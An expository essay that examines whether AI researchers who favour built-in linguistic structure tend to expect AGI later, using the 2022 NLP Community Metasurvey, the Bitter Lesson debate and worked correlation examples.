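# Survey evidence linking researchers' views on inductive bias to their expectations about AGI

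## Inductive bias, AGI timelines and why they might be linked

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about how much knowledge to put into a machine before it starts to learn. Some think experts must supply a good deal of it, such as rules of grammar or logical operations. Others prefer to start with a general learning method and give it more data and computing power. Researchers also disagree about whether and when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will arrive. The people who think machines need expert knowledge might well be the ones who expect AGI late, but surveys can test that idea only in part. The best-known survey to touch on both subjects covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael,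 Holtzman and colleagues (2022) report opinions about AGI from this survey but no predicted dates, because they did not ask for any.

### One set of sentences, two rules

A finite set of examples always fits more than one rule. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one of those rules over another. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) give a simple case in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* Someone points at a blue triangle and calls it a "blick". One learner concludes that "blick" means triangle and another that it means anything blue, although the example fits both rules equally well.

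Suppose two learners are working out how to turn English statements into questions from pairs such as "The zebra does chuckle" and "Does the zebra chuckle?" Both might work out that the helping verb, "does", moves to the front, but the examples don't show which helping verb moves when a sentence has two. One learner may have picked up the rule "move the first one", and the other "move the one that belongs to the main verb". Given "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the first learner produces "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" and the second produces the correct "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" The correct rule is hierarchical, meaning that it depends on how the words group into phrases and not just on their order.

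McCoy and colleagues ran this experiment on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal weights. They trained the networks on sentences that fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences on which the rules gave different results. Two common designs, the GRU and the LSTM, both read a sentence word by word, and engineers often treat them as interchangeable. With the same attention mechanism (the part that lets a network draw on earlier words), the typical GRU opened the question with the right verb in 78% of test sentences and the typical LSTM in 5%. Part of the gap seems to arise because the GRU keeps its internal values within a fixed range and the LSTM does not. When McCoy and colleagues added such a limit to the LSTM, its figure rose to 43%, even though the limit has no obvious connection with grammar. Every learning system has inductive biases, including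 some that its designers never thought about.

Built-in structure is the narrower case of inductive bias that experts put in deliberately, such as grammar rules, symbolic operations or mechanisms copied from human cognition. McCoy and colleagues also tested networks of this kind. Only those that received the correct grammatical tree for each sentence followed the hierarchical rule both for questions and for a second task, changing the tense of verbs. Another network, designed to form trees by itself, scored 5% on the questions, no better than the ordinary LSTM, so building in structure does not always produce the intended bias.

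*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) reviews experiments in which ordinary networks did learn the hierarchical rule, after training on very large collections of text or long past the usual stopping point. The paper also reports getting hierarchical behaviour without supplying any trees, by adding a stack, a last-in-first-out memory that suits nested phrases. This success was limited, with average accuracy reaching 32% in one case, compared with typically 0% in earlier work. People who favour built-in structure can cite the stack as support, while those who favour scaling, which means using more computing power, data and model size with largely the same methods, can cite the large text collections.

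Cognitive scientists have an older version of this argument, about children. Nativists hold that the mind begins with many specialised systems for learning particular things, such as language or the behaviour of objects. Empiricists hold that it begins with a few general mechanisms that learn nearly everything. Margolis and Laurence, in *In Defense of Nativism*, stress that the two views are ends of a continuum, and that both sides accept that some of the mind is innate and much is learned. The question rule above is a standard example in this debate. Children reliably learn the hierarchical version, and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they hear too few sentences like the one about the dancing zebras to do so without an innate bias. Other linguists dispute how rare such sentences are. Many researchers in the field hold intermediate views. The psychologist Susan Carey, for example, proposes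 innate systems for objects, agents and number but leaves a large place for learning (see Cain, *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*).

*Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' announcement of a 2017 debate, explicitly draws the parallel with AI. Still, a view about children does not settle the question for machines. A nativist could think that children need an innate grammar because they hear so little language, but that a machine with vastly more text can do without one.

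### The Bitter Lesson and the case for structure

The best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI systems comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) starts from the falling price of computation. The available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so adding human knowledge looks like the way to improve a system. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and the methods that can use it, which he identifies as search and learning, overtake the hand-built ones.

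He supports this with examples from chess, Go and speech recognition. In 1997, a program using massive search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. About twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems with hand-coded knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract in the 1970s. By his account, built-in knowledge helped at first in each case and satisfied the researchers, but progress then stalled and a more general method did better.

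The pattern is strong, but Sutton chose the cases and does not look for counterexamples. His computer vision example also fits the pattern less well than the others. He grants that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same filter at every position in an image and so builds in an assumption about images. The history best supports a preference for a small amount of very general structure.

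Convolution also complicated a debate at Stanford in February 2018 between Yann LeCun, who is famous for convolutional networks, and Christopher Manning, a prominent advocate of building linguistic structure into learning systems. Abigail See moderated the debate and wrote it up in *Deep learning structure and innate priors* (2018). Manning called structure a "necessary good", arguing that it lets a system learn more from less data and at a higher level of abstraction. He also argued that since language is recursive (phrases contain phrases), the architecture should be recursive too. He complained that huge datasets had sent computational linguistics off track by rewarding simple, inefficient systems that succeed through superficial matching. He wanted only what he called "primitives and scaffolding", not a return to complete hand-written grammars.

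LeCun called structure a "necessary evil" because any structure imposes assumptions that are wrong for some of the data, and a better learning method may make those assumptions obsolete. He guessed that even convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years. He said the brain has no innate convolution but still learns the same low-level visual features.

Manning and LeCun both thought that the systems of 2018 needed some structure, and both wanted machines that learn with less supervision. They disagreed about whether structure was the key to such learning, as Manning thought, or something to be gained through it, as LeCun thought. Manning also conceded that the right structure is hard to find in practice and does not always improve results. According to Marasović (2018), in *NLP's generalization problem, and how researchers are tackling it*, the NLP community broadly sided with Manning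 at the time, even though models with linguistic biases were not winning on many benchmarks.

### From built-in structure to late AGI

AGI has no settled definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores systems from 0% to 100% on abilities taken from human cognitive tests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to both definitions, partly because human abilities are not truly general and partly because Hassabis's version seems to leave out physical tasks. These differences matter when collecting forecasts, because two people who agree about the technology can give dates decades apart if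 only one of them requires AGI to perform physical tasks.

A timeline is a person's expectation of when AGI, or AI with comparably large effects, will arrive. It may be a single year or a set of probabilities, such as 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2045. Sometimes it is only a lower bound, as when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027.

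The simplest route from a view about inductive bias to a view about timelines has three premises:

1. AGI needs built-in structure.
2. Current systems lack it.
3. Supplying it will take a long time.

Someone who accepts all three premises should expect AGI late. If people who believe in built-in structure usually accept the other two premises as well, a survey should find a negative correlation between the strength of that belief and the expectation of AGI soon. But each premise can be false even if the other two are true.

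Sutton and LeCun reject the claim that AGI needs built-in structure, but that does not make them optimistic about currently popular systems. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that large language models, which learn to predict text, are a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. A researcher with his views would give anti-structure answers in a survey while doubting that current systems lead to AGI, and every such respondent weakens the predicted correlation.

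The argument also has a gap just before its first premise, because a person can think that language needs built-in structure without thinking that AGI does, if they see language as a small part of intelligence. LeCun came close to this view when he remarked, in See's account, that language is neither that complicated nor crucial to general intelligence. Manning strongly disagreed with him.

Marcus is a useful case for the claim that current systems lack structure, because he has argued for more of it for decades. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he maintains that pure language models will not reach AGI without symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. Yet in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he argues that a leading product, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, already uses such techniques. Its leaked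 source code contains a large block of explicit if-then rules. This may not be the relevant kind of structure, since rules around a network do not change how the network generalises from its training data. Marcus himself treats it as only a first step.

One could also deny the premise by saying that networks have already learned the structure. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that language models do learn nontrivial linguistic structure. That would satisfy someone who thinks AGI needs structure from any source, but not someone who insists that experts must build it in.

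The claim about delay may be the weakest of the three. Manning's concession supports it, as does the tree-forming network that failed to form the right rule. But if structure lets machines learn from less data, as Manning argued, then someone who believes firmly in built-in structure might expect fast progress once the field adopts it, and so have a short timeline.

As a rough illustration, suppose a researcher is certain that AGI needs built-in structure but gives each of the other two premises a 70% chance. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three premises hold is only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. One should therefore probably expect only a weak negative correlation, even if the hypothesis is broadly right.

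### Measuring the link

The Spearman correlation, the usual measure for survey answers of this kind, shows how closely two rankings of the same people agree. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no consistent tendency for one ranking to rise or fall with the other) to +1 (the same order). Here are five imaginary respondents, with rank 5 for the strongest belief in built-in structure and rank 5 for the earliest AGI date.

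| Respondent | Belief in structure (rank) | AGI date | Earliness (rank) | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 5 | 2060 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Bruno | 4 | 2050 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 3 | 2090 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Deng | 2 | 2032 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Elif | 1 | 2040 | 4 | −3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 32. With n people and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)). Here that gives 1 − 192 ÷ 120, or −0.6. Believers in structure tend to expect AGI later, but there are exceptions. Carla, for example, is in the middle on structure but gives the latest date. The result would be the same if she had said 2500, because only the order counts.

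Five people are too few to support a conclusion. Of the 120 possible orders for the second ranking, 21 give a correlation of −0.6 or lower, so chance alone would produce such a result about one time in six. Real surveys have more people but fewer answer options, which produces many ties. Each tied respondent gets the average of the positions the tied group occupies, and the analyst computes an ordinary (Pearson) correlation on those ranks, because the shortcut formula is no longer exact.

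Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of ranks that a straight-line fit to the other set explains. A correlation of −0.6 gives 36% and one of −0.3 gives only 9%, so halving a correlation cuts this share to a quarter. The share describes variation across the group, so a figure of 36% does not mean that 36% of respondents fit the pattern or that a belief in structure supplies 36% of anyone's reasons.

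The correlation also doesn't show whether either opinion causes the other. Swapping the two rankings changes the sign of each difference but not its square, so the correlation stays the same. Asha may expect AGI late because she thinks machines need grammar. She may just as well have decided that AGI is far off and then concluded that today's methods must be missing something, or a degree in linguistics may have given her both opinions.

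## What the 2022 survey of language researchers asked, and whom

In May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey (the Metasurvey), which asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with each of 32 contentious statements about the field. It also asked them what share of their colleagues would agree. The idea came from the PhilPapers Surveys, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers both kinds of question. Michael and colleagues wanted to find out where researchers misjudge each other's views, because those who do may waste effort defending a position that hardly anyone disputes.

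In 2020 OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times as large as its predecessor, and when the survey ran, researchers were arguing bitterly about whether such models understood anything and whether building ever larger ones was good science. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about this period, including Julian Michael, the survey's first author, who remembers "a field in crisis". The survey closed about five months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

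### Drafting the statements

The team brainstormed a long list of issues that researchers often discussed and publicly disagreed about, then voted to keep roughly 30. Michael (2022) told potential respondents in *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey* that the selection was a "subjective and biased subset of questions".

In February and March 2022, Michael tested drafts on about 26 people in six groups, mostly from computer science and linguistics departments in the United States. He then asked them over Zoom which statements seemed leading or hard to answer, and the team changed the wording accordingly. In the comments on *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a post about the results by survey co-author Sam Bowman, a reader complained that the statements were hard to compare because they switch between "will", "is likely" and "plausible". Bowman accepted the point and said that much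 of the variation came from pilot participants, who had pushed the team towards framings that people saw as controversial. Choosing wording this way suits a survey of controversies but works poorly for forecasting questions.

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral answer because the team wanted people to take a side, and it told anyone with even a slight preference to choose one of the weak answers. Someone whose view was "depends, leaning negative" therefore counted as weakly disagreeing. People who couldn't choose could answer that they knew too little, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to say. On each statement, fewer than 20% chose one of these three answers. The published percentages exclude them and combine weak with full agreement, so "57% agreed" means that 57% of those who took a side agreed or weakly agreed.

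Respondents made their predictions by choosing one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and Michael and colleagues counted each choice as the middle of its band. The team found that respondents who were completely confident in their predictions missed by 20.9 points on average and did no better than the others.

### The 327 respondents

The team emailed members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society, and handed out flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. They also posted on Twitter, WeChat and several Slack channels, and wrote personally to 568 authors who had published at least eight papers in the society's main venues since 2019. They promised to donate $10 to a charity of the respondent's choice for each completed survey.

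Only 3% of respondents said they had last heard of the survey through an advertisement at the Dublin conference, compared with 37% through Twitter and 21% through the society's email. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine that the team gave out a large part of the survey at the conference, but his impression may come from having received it there himself.

Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the analysis covers only the 327 in the target group, defined as people who had co-authored at least two papers in the society's main venues from 2019 to 2022. Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 such authors in the society's online archive, so the 327 make up about 5% of the group. Press coverage sometimes confuses these numbers. The Decoder's *Where AI researchers agree and where they don't*, for example, applies the 5% to all 480 participants, although 153 of them were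 outside the target group.

The 327 respondents were not a random sample. About 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the society's members, and only 8% lived in Asia or the Pacific, compared with 26%. Academics made up 73% and people in industry 22%. Two-thirds were men, roughly the same share as at an earlier ACL conference. More than 75% used Twitter to keep up with NLP. The team considered reweighting the answers to correct for such imbalances but decided against it, partly because so few people in Asia had responded that giving their answers more weight would mostly have amplified noise.

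Even a random sample of 327 would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way for a result near 50%. The difference between 50% and 51% is therefore too small to interpret, and the survey doesn't establish that a majority of the field believes in built-in structure. The 57% who saw progress towards AGI would narrowly indicate a majority on this basis, but the margin doesn't cover the effects of recruiting through Twitter and the team's own contacts.

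### The statements on structure and AGI

The most relevant of the survey's six sections are the one on scale, inductive bias and neighbouring sciences and the one on AGI and major risks. Each has four statements, paraphrased here and given short names.

| Item | Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, will be enough to practically solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
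| Structure | Explicit, general-purpose representations of language structure, based on linguistic theory, will be necessary for some important NLP problems | 50% | 38% |
| Expert-bias | Strong inductive biases designed by experts will be necessary for some important NLP problems | 51% | 37% |
| Citation | One or more of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will probably draw clearly on the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% |
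| Priority | NLP researchers should make understanding AGI's potential development, benefits and risks a significant priority | 58% | 56% |
| Progress | Recent large-scale modelling, for example of language, is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Revolution | Automation of labour through AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
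| Catastrophe | Decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

In another section, the survey asked whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power (the understanding item). 51% of respondents agreed that it could, and the average prediction of that share was 49%.

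The published paper gives two predictions for the expert-bias item, 31% in the main text and 37% in the charts. The higher one is almost certainly right. According to an appendix, respondents underestimated support for the structure, expert-bias and citation items by 12 to 19 points. A prediction of 37% would be 14 points too low, while 31% would be 20 points too low, which is outside that range.

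Respondents overestimated support for the scaling item by 30 points, the largest error in the survey. People who are unsure tend to guess near 50%, and that alone might explain much of this error. That tendency can't explain why respondents underestimated support for the structure and expert-bias items, because actual agreement with those was about 50% and the average guesses were further from the middle. Many respondents apparently believed that their field had largely given up on built-in structure. Prominent people on social media may have given them that impression, or they may have expected more people from industry to take part. The average guess for the structure item was close to the men's actual rate of agreement (42%) and far below the women's (65%).

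This mistaken impression may have affected the answers. A researcher who thinks everyone else puts too much faith in scaling has a reason to agree with the structure item in protest. Michael and colleagues suggest treating the answers as something between sincere belief and signalling.

Many respondents who rejected the scaling item also rejected the structure item. Half of those who took a side disagreed with the structure item, and 17% agreed with the scaling item, so at least 33% must have rejected both (ignoring small differences in who opted out). These people presumably expect NLP to need new methods, but not ones based on linguistic theory.

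### No dates

Bowman wrote in *Survey of NLP Researchers* that the survey "didn't target AGI timelines". Forecasts from the same summer of when human-level AI will arrive come instead from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which covered authors at machine-learning conferences.

The Metasurvey's format allowed for dates. One statement predicted that an "NLP winter", in which funding and jobs fall by at least half, would come within 10 years, and another predicted that it would come within 30. 30% of respondents agreed with the first and 62% with the second, so about a third seem to have expected the winter between 10 and 30 years away. A similar pair of statements about AGI would have given a rough timeline for each respondent.

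Without such a pair, one has to infer timelines from the other statements, and their wording makes this difficult. The structure and expert-bias items both contain "necessary" and "some", so someone can agree with them because of a few hard problems, such as translating a language with very little written text or checking a long contract for contradictions. It doesn't follow that AGI needs built-in structure, particularly if AGI only has to match people at most tasks. Michael and colleagues mistakenly report the 50% as a view about what it will take to solve "any important problem" in NLP, which is a much stronger claim than the one respondents saw.

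The expert-bias item also covers several rather different things: universal grammar (Chomsky's idea of an innate grammar common to all people), symbolic systems and "cognitively-inspired computational primitives". Attention, which language models already use, arguably belongs in the last group, though it is probably not a "strong" bias. A respondent who counts attention could agree with the item and still be content with the systems of 2022.

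The progress item also does not specify how far away AGI is. Researchers can call language models a significant step whether they think the models have solved one of two remaining problems or one of twenty. The item gives reinforcement learning as a second example of large-scale modelling, so even someone who shares Sutton's low opinion of language models might agree with it.

The 57% also cannot be counted as people who expected scaling to lead to AGI, because the survey included no statement about that belief. Dugan nevertheless told Quanta Magazine that the survey revealed a "completely crazy side" of the field that held it. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing techniques would be enough even for NLP, so at least 40% of respondents must have agreed with the progress item while rejecting the scaling item.

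The revolution and catastrophe items do have a time limit, "this century", but in 2022 that left 78 years. They also use "plausibly" or "plausible", which Michael and colleagues concede could mean anything from possible to likely. The reader who complained about the wording in a comment on Bowman's post suggested that some people might call a 1% chance plausible. A respondent who expected an upheaval by 2030 and one who gave it a 5% chance by 2100 could both have agreed.

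The revolution item is about labour automation and doesn't mention AGI. About 23% of respondents agreed with that item but disagreed that AGI should be a priority for the field.

Summaries of the results tend to lose these details. The paper labels the revolution item "AI could soon lead to revolutionary societal change", and Quanta Magazine quotes this label as one of the positions in the survey. Michael and colleagues state that respondents saw only the full statements, and the full statement for this item does not contain the word "soon". Bowman's post lists the same result under the heading "AGI could be revolutionary". It also lists the priority item under "NLP is on a path to AGI", although someone who thinks AGI improbable could still want the field to study it. Anyone who read only the labels and headings might well conclude that most NLP researchers expected AGI soon.

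The team deliberately left AGI undefined because some respondents would have objected to any definition. It told respondents to use the term as they thought the community should use it. This was reasonable for a survey about a controversy and probably kept people from opting out, but two people who agreed with the progress item may have had very different systems in mind.

The progress item is still the Metasurvey's best substitute for a question about timelines. A person who sees no significant progress has less reason to expect AGI within a decade, so those who disagree with the item probably expect later dates on average. The relationship is likely to be weak, though, as three imaginary respondents can show.

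### Three respondents with the same answers

Farid, Greta and Hiro all take the survey in June 2022, and they cannot be told apart in the data. They agree with the structure, expert-bias, citation, priority and revolution items, and weakly agree with the progress item. They disagree with the scaling item and weakly disagree with the catastrophe item.

Farid uses "AGI" for a system that can do most work that people do at a computer. He thinks language models will soon manage nearly all of it. He agreed with the structure item because he thinks a few tasks, such as checking contracts, will need an explicit representation of each clause. He believes engineers could add that in a year or two, and that some of those tasks aren't essential to AGI. He expects AGI in 2030.

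Greta defines AGI more strictly, as a system that matches a well-educated adult at every kind of thinking. She believes that AGI and language both require built-in structure, and that researchers don't yet know what the right structure is. She thinks language models are a significant step because they supply the broad knowledge that older symbolic systems lacked. She expects researchers to take about 25 years to find the missing structure, and gives 2048 as her date for AGI.

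Hiro thinks AGI must also be able to cook, repair a roof and look after a toddler. He agrees with the structure item because he works on languages with few written texts and doubts anyone will ever collect enough data for a general learning method to handle them. That reason has nothing to do with AGI. He considers language models a real advance, but thinks robots with human dexterity are a century away and gives 2120 as his date for AGI. He could still agree with the revolution item, because he believes automating office work would transform society long before AGI arrives.

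The dates span 90 years. Only Greta reasons as the hypothesis predicts, from a need for built-in structure to a long wait for AGI. The survey would have distinguished the three if it had included a pair of statements like those on the NLP winter, one that AGI would come within 10 years and one that it would come within 30. Farid would have agreed with both, Greta only with the second, and Hiro with neither.

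People with the same timeline can also give different answers. A fourth researcher might share Greta's date of 2048 but disagree with the progress item because she expects AGI to come from a method not derived from today's large models. An analyst who used the progress item to infer timelines would separate her from Greta and group Greta with Hiro, even though Greta's and Hiro's dates are 72 years apart.

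## How strongly the answers go together

The Metasurvey contains no dates, so its closest test of the hypothesis is whether people who agreed with the structure item tended to disagree with the progress item. Michael and colleagues calculated a Spearman correlation for all 496 pairs of statements but printed numbers only for some of the largest. This pair is not among them, which at least limits how large its correlation can be.

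For these calculations, the team ranked the answers as follows: disagree, weakly disagree, opted out, weakly agree, agree. Someone who called a statement ill-posed therefore counts as halfway between weak disagreement and weak agreement. This is an odd way to treat someone who rejects the question, but the results were nearly identical when the team excluded everyone who had opted out.

### The published correlations

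The 2022 version of the paper lists the 20 largest correlations between statements from different sections of the survey. Eight of them involve the structure, scaling or progress item.

| Pair of statements | Correlation | Shared variation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and progress | +0.42 | 18% | +0.33 to +0.51 |
| Understanding and structure | −0.38 | 14% | −0.47 to −0.28 |
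| Structure and "more insights from other fields" | +0.35 | 12% | +0.25 to +0.44 |
| Structure and "too much focus on scale" | +0.34 | 12% | +0.24 to +0.43 |
| Understanding and scaling | +0.30 | 9% | +0.20 to +0.40 |
| Structure and multimodal understanding | −0.30 | 9% | −0.40 to −0.20 |
| Scaling and multimodal understanding | +0.29 | 8% | +0.19 to +0.39 |
| Progress and "text-only tests can measure understanding" | +0.28 | 8% | +0.18 to +0.38 |

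The multimodal statement is a version of the understanding item about a model that learns from images or other sensory data as well as text. 67% agreed with it. The shared variation is the square of the correlation. The intervals come from a standard approximation for a random sample of 327 people.

The directions of the correlations fit the familiar debate. People who thought a text-only model could understand language were more likely to see progress towards AGI and to think that scaling would be enough, and less likely to think NLP needs linguistic structure. Those who thought structure was needed were more likely to say that the field focuses too much on scale. Michael and colleagues see a hint of optimist and pessimist camps in this, but the 2023 version describes all the correlations as "weak to moderate". Even the +0.42 correlation leaves more than 80% of the variation in people's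 ranks on the progress item unexplained.

The expert-bias item is not in the list of 20, although it is the only statement in the survey that mentions inductive biases by name. Its correlation with the understanding item must therefore be no larger than about 0.28 in either direction, compared with −0.38 for the structure item. The survey thus provides better evidence linking doubts about language models to a belief in built-in linguistic structure than to a belief in expert-designed biases in general. This may be because the expert-bias item covers a mixture of things.

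Another missing pair is the scaling item and the complaint about too much focus on scale. Their correlation is also no larger than about 0.28, though one might expect them to be near opposites. Presumably many people doubted that scaling would solve everything but thought the field was putting about the right amount of effort into it, and a few may have expected scaling to succeed but still wanted more variety in research. Since two statements about scaling correlate this weakly, a strong correlation between the structure and progress items, which are about different subjects, would be surprising.

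### A limit on the missing figure

The correlation between structure and progress appears only as a coloured square in a heat map of all the pairs. The colour bar runs from −1 to +1, and the squares contain no numbers. Outsiders can't simply recalculate the correlation, because the team told respondents it would publish only statistical aggregates.

The list of 20 still limits how strongly answers on scale and structure can correlate with answers on AGI and major risks. The survey's six sections contain 6, 4, 4, 3, 7 and 8 statements, which makes 79 pairs within sections and 417 across them. Michael and colleagues ranked the 417 pairs by the size of their correlation and printed the top 20, down to 0.28. Sixteen of the 417 pairs join one of the four statements on scale and structure to one of the four on AGI and major risks. None of the sixteen made the list, so each must have a correlation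 of at most about 0.28, positive or negative.

The square of 0.28 is 0.078, so the structure and progress items share at most about 8% of their variation. The 2023 version lists only the top 10 pairs, the lowest at 0.34, so it would give a looser limit of about 12%.

This reasoning depends on the list being correct, and one of its rows looks odd. It gives a correlation of +0.38 between the view that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value and the view that multimodal models could understand language, which have no obvious connection. The second view may be mislabeled. The complaint that the field focuses too much on benchmarks would make much more sense there, and its survey number, 5-2, differs by one digit from the multimodal statement's, 4-2. This is only a guess, but that mistake would not affect the limit, which would fail only if the correct label belonged to one of the sixteen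 pairs.

The limit also applies to positive correlations, so on this evidence alone, respondents who believed in structure could have been slightly more likely than others to see progress towards AGI.

### What −0.28 would mean in practice

If the correlation is as negative as the limit allows, 100 researchers would divide roughly as shown in the table below, given that 50% accepted the structure item and 57% the progress item. The table is approximate because it treats both statements as yes-or-no questions and applies the Spearman figure to them directly.

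| | Accept progress item | Reject progress item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept structure item | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Reject structure item | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

About 43% of the believers in structure would accept the progress item, compared with about 71% of the others. The difference is substantial, but someone who used a researcher's answer on structure to guess the answer on progress would still be wrong 37 times in 100. That is only six fewer mistakes than the 43 they would make by guessing "accept" for everyone.

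With a correlation of −0.16, the percentages would be 49% and 65%. With no correlation, both would be 57%.

The table probably exaggerates the difference. Reducing a scale of several answers to yes or no usually weakens a correlation because it discards information about how firmly people hold their opinions. If both opinions followed a bell curve and the full answers had a correlation of −0.28, the gap between the two percentages would be about 20 points instead of 28.

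The AGI section has one actual comparison of this kind. Of the respondents who thought AGI should be a priority for the field, 74% also accepted the progress item, compared with 37% of those who did not. Michael and colleagues call these two views "highly correlated". When both are treated as yes-or-no answers, their correlation is about +0.37. The largest gap that the limit allows between believers and non-believers in structure is about three-quarters of the gap between people who do and don't consider AGI a priority.

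A correlation of 0.28 can correspond to a larger gap when one of the statements is unpopular. Only 17% accepted the scaling item. If it had a correlation of +0.28 with the progress item, about 88% of those who accepted it would see progress towards AGI, compared with 51% of everyone else. The correlation would still be modest because so few people accepted the scaling item. The limit therefore allows the small group of firm believers in scaling to be nearly unanimous about progress, even though scaling can't account for most of the disagreement in the field.

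### Two correlations do not fix a third

Believers in structure tend to doubt that text-only models could understand language, and people with such doubts tend to see less progress towards AGI. It does not necessarily follow that believers in structure tend to see less progress, so the missing figure cannot simply be filled in from the published ones. Correlations do not have to carry over in the way that causes do in everyday reasoning, where, as Significance's *Correlation and causation explained* points out, people readily accept that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C.

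Multiplying the two known correlations gives −0.38 × 0.42, or about −0.16. This is a reasonable guess if one knows nothing else, but the range of possible values around it is enormous. For any two known correlations a and b, the third must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = −0.38 and b = 0.42, the square root is about 0.84, so consistency alone allows the third correlation to be anywhere from about −1.0 to +0.68. The formula also applies to Spearman correlations, because they are ordinary correlations between ranks.

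The two known correlations determine the sign of the third only if their squares add up to more than 1, according to R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least*. Here the squares add up to 0.32. Two equal correlations would each have to exceed 0.71 to meet this condition, and no correlation between sections of the Metasurvey is larger than 0.43.

To show why, the following table divides 1,000 imaginary researchers into four groups by their answers on understanding and structure. The last three columns give the number in each group who accept the progress item under three assumptions about the missing correlation.

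| Understanding item | Structure item | Researchers | Accept progress if −0.16 | Accept progress if 0 | Accept progress if −0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 160 | 124 | 125 | 109 |
| Accept | Reject | 350 | 271 | 270 | 286 |
| Reject | Accept | 340 | 121 | 160 | 107 |
| Reject | Reject | 150 | 54 | 15 | 68 |

In all three populations, as in the survey, 51% accept the understanding item, 50% the structure item and 57% the progress item. The understanding item's correlations with the other two also match the published values when answers are approximated as yes or no. The published figures alone are therefore not enough to tell the three populations apart.

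In the −0.16 column, people's answers on structure make no difference to their answers on progress once their answers on understanding are known. This is the assumption behind multiplying the two correlations. Whether or not they believe in structure, about 77% of people who think text-only models could understand language accept the progress item, compared with about 36% of those who don't think so. Believers in structure accept it less often overall only because more of them doubt that such models could understand language.

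In the column for a correlation of 0, 285 believers in structure and 285 non-believers accept the progress item. In this case, opinions about structure and progress are unrelated, but each affects the answer on understanding. Someone impressed by recent models is more likely to say that a text-only model could understand language, and someone who thinks language needs explicit structure is less likely to. These two effects alone would produce both published correlations.

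The two columns differ mainly in the last row, which covers people who reject both the understanding item and the structure item. They might include researchers who think language gets its meaning from bodily experience, which neither text nor grammar can supply. If 36% of the group see progress towards AGI, the missing correlation is about −0.16. If only 10% do, and people who accept the structure item but reject the understanding item are more positive, the correlation disappears. The published figures don't establish what this group thinks.

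A commenter in the online discussion *When is correlation transitive* makes the same distinction in causal terms. If A is correlated with B, and B with C, then A and C are often correlated too when B transmits an effect between them or causes both, but not when A and C both cause B. Another comment adds that anyone who has beliefs about what drives the correlations should use those beliefs instead of relying on the product alone.

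Both kinds of effect are probably present. Whether researchers think language models understand anything is an obvious reason for them to see or not see progress towards AGI, which supports a negative correlation. But their answer on understanding may also follow from the other two opinions, which would bring the correlation closer to zero. The best guess seems to be a modest negative correlation, around −0.1 or −0.2.

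Assuming that all three items are yes-or-no questions narrows the range allowed by consistency alone to between −0.87 and +0.20, because each person's answers must fit one of eight combinations. The limit from the list of 20 rules out more of the large negative values. Together they suggest a figure between about −0.28 and +0.20, although the upper end depends on the approximation.

The expert-bias item would probably have a weaker correlation with progress. Its correlation with understanding is at most about 0.28 in absolute value, and multiplying that by 0.42 gives at most about 0.12.

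### How much could be chance

All these figures describe the 327 people who answered. If answers to two statements were unrelated among NLP researchers generally, a random sample of 327 would still produce a correlation above 0.11 or below −0.11 about one time in twenty. Michael and colleagues therefore treat 0.11 as the threshold for statistical significance. The missing figure could be above or below that threshold.

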